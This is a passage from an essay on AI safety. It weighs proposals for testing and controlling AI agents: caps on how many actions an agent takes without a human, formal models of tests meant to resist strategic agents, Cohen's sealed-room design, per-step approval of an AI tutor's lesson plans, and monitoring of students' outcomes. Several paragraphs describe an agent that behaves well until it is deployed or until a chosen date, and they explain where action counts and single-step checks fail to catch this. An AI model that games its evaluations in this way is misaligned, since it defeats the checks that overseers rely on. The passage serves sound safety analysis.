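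*Existential risks from AI?*, an April 2024 post on the blog Judgment Misguided, objected that Cohen and colleagues misunderstand reinforcement learning. Like Turner's essay, it argued that an agent trained by reward need not want reward. It added that an engineer would have to build in self-interest on purpose and would have little reason to. This objection weakens the claim that advanced agents will seize control of their reward, but it doesn't rebut the argument about testing, because an agent with any long-term goal may gain from behaving well until it is deployed.

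In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) accepts the dilemma but objects to using training computation as the measure. Much of an agent's ability to plan comes from computation it does while running, and developers can split that work among many copies or store results for later. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very little risk, regulators can allow T. Regulators can count actions without understanding the agent's goals or observing the whole environment.

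The rule assumes that one more action never adds much risk. That seems reasonable for a tutor writing another hint, but less so when the extra action completes a plan, as when an agent sends a message after many steps of preparation. Osogami himself notes that an agent could behave harmlessly until a chosen date. A record of safe sequences before that date would be misleading, however long they were.

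Kovařík and colleagues offer a more hopeful reply. They want testers to state their assumptions in a formal model, as with the coding assistant, and to design tests that remain informative when the agent acts strategically. This could improve tests of agents that recognise only some evaluations. It would not help much with an agent that recognised all of them, and no one can say with confidence how far future agents are from that point.

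### Bounds, single steps and outcomes

Instead of verifying the criterion, developers can sometimes limit what depends on it. In the interview, Cohen described a design in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and receives reward only until the episode ends. To leave, the person must press a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the outside world, but none of those effects can change its reward.

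The sealed room strengthens a bound on the horizon because it also blocks the agent's influence on the outside world during the episode. An ordinary chatbot with short episodes has no such barrier. The sealed room still relies on the agent having learned to care only about the episode's reward, and Cohen acknowledged that the isolation would make it inconvenient for many commercial uses. The design is also a poor fit for a tutor, whose purpose is to have an effect after the lesson.

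For a tutor, checks on single steps are more practical. A teacher could approve each week's lesson plan before the tutor used it, and the school could prevent the tutor from contacting students or changing records between reviews. The teacher would need to know only whether the plan was good, not why the tutor proposed it. This protects the student from harm that a teacher can recognise within one plan, but less so from a series of plans that each look sensible and together make the student dependent on the tutor. The teacher would therefore also need to review the whole series from time to time.

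The school could also measure students' outcomes. If it followed 300 students until the spring and none gave up mathematics, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true dropout rate was below about 1 per cent for similar students taught by the same version of the tutor. Comparing them with students randomly assigned to ordinary lessons would show whether the tutor helped. A tutor could not pass this check just by behaving well in a short trial, because the check measures students' actual progress.

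Outcome monitoring is slow, and the developer may replace the model before the results arrive. It also detects harm only after the fact. A school can give extra lessons to students whose tutor taught them badly for a term, so late detection may be acceptable there. An agent that controls a power grid could do irreversible damage on its first serious failure, so its operators would have to rely on limits and approvals that apply before it acts.
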